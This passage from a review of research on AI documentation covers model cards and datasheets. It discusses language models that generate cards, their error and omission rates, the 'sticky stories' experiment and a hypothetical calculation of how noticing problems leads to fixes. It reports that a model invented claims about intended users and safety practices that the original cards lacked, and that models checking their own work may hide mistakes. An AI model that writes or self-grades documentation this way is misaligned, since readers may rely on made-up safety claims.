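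Other language models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, then checked each section against the files it cited. They found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards and one to three wrong sections in each of the others. In total, they found about 31 wrong sections out of roughly 1,600 (2%). Most of these contradicted their sources, for example by giving the wrong size for a dataset, and about a quarter contained guesses that the sources did not support.

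These figures are promising, but no person confirmed which sections were right or wrong. A language model helped to mark its own work, which may have hidden some mistakes. However, some of the reported errors came from files that the researchers had shortened before the check, or from sources that disagreed.

The training-data section was empty in 17 of the generated cards, compared with three of the originals, and the caveats section was empty in 12, compared with three. The people who wrote the original cards evidently knew things that weren't recorded in the other files. Results for combinations of groups, such as older women, were missing from 41 of the generated cards and 44 of the originals. Software that only reads files cannot report an error rate that nobody has measured. An AI agent with access to the model and suitable test data could run the missing tests, but Toma and colleagues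 did not try that. They also chose models with long, detailed cards, and most of these models probably had better supporting material than an obscure model would.

Omissions were also common in a larger test, *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which ten language models wrote cards for models and datasets from research papers alone, using 2,541 cases. The best language model left out 21% of the sections that a model card should have contained and 30% of those for a dataset card. On average, the ten did well on explicit facts such as a model's size but filled in fewer than half of the sections on ethical considerations. Giving the best language model more source material hardly helped. Its score may also be inflated, because it had selected the evidence for the reference cards that its own cards were compared with.

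Ethics was a weak point even in a much easier task. Toma and colleagues asked an older Gemini model to rearrange existing cards under standard headings without adding anything, and this time people checked the results. The median card kept about 94% of its original information. The model invented text about the intended users in 15 of the 48 cards, typically by adding groups such as businesses and educators. It also added text about ethics in 15 cards. In ten cards it copied the template's instructions into the ethics section, and in another it added broad claims about safety practices that were absent from the original card. Toma and colleagues consider most of these additions vague and easy to correct. An invented safety practice seems more serious, because a reader may rely on it.

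Newer language models probably make fewer mistakes than the ones in these tests. Even a perfectly accurate card could have a drawback if its writer no longer has to think, which is why the designers of datasheets opposed automatic answers. Neither Toma and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues studied the people who write cards, so they cannot show whether automation removes that reflection.

In the story experiment, several people who read ordinary stories skimmed them or tried to use them as their own answers, and one asked, "So can I just copy and paste it". Nobody who read sticky stories did this. This suggests that text from a language model can replace thinking or provoke it, depending on what it contains and what the reader has to do with it. A smooth paragraph headed "Ethical considerations" seems likely to replace thinking, while a question such as "Why did you train on loans from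 2018, when you lent to so few people under 30?" might provoke it.

Authors who would never have written a card also lose nothing when one is generated for them, and readers of a model with no other documentation clearly benefit from an accurate summary of its files. The risk is greater in a company that requires a card before launch, because an author there can submit a generated card and pass a check for empty sections without having considered any of them. Zhang and colleagues want people to review generated cards as drafts, but people will have to do that review under the same deadlines that kept them from writing cards.

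Researchers could partly settle this with a simple experiment: plant a problem in the data and see which of two groups of authors notices it. One group would correct a finished draft. The other would get the questions first, with software filling in only dates, version numbers and test results.

### From noticing a problem to preventing harm

None of these experiments followed a problem all the way to a decision about a product, or to the people the product affects.

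| Experiment | What the researchers measured | What would show a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| DocML (Bhat and colleagues) | Text that authors added in about 40 minutes | Authors change a model, or readers avoid misusing it |
| New cards for 42 models (Liang and colleagues) | Weekly downloads | More users choose a model that suits their purpose |
| Datasheet for face data (Boyd) | Ethical problems that engineers noticed | Engineers repair the dataset or refuse to use it |
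| Sticky stories (*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*) | Time, kinds of harm listed and nine people's later accounts | Independent checks find safer products |
| Automatic cards (Toma and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues) | Errors and missing sections | Readers make better choices and authors still find problems |

A team must notice a problem before it can deliberately fix it, but how much noticing achieves depends on what happens next. Suppose 100 product teams each have a serious fairness problem. Thirty notice it, half of those raise it with the product manager, and the manager agrees to a fix in one case out of five, so three problems get fixed. If datasheets doubled the number of teams that noticed, six would get fixed. If managers instead agreed in three cases out of five, nine would get fixed. With both changes, 18 would.

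These numbers are invented, but they show why better documents could have a substantial effect in one company and almost none in another. If managers refuse every costly fix, doubling the number of problems that teams notice would only make the teams more frustrated. A good datasheet could be one of the cheapest improvements available to a company whose managers are willing to act but hear of few problems.

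Finding out would take a large trial. Researchers would need about 750 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from three fixes per 100 teams to six. Few companies have that many teams, but the financial company with thousands of teams building models would have enough. It could give half of its teams datasheets or sticky stories at the design stage. It would then need to record which problems every team found, who decided what to do about them, and how large the disparities were six months after launch.
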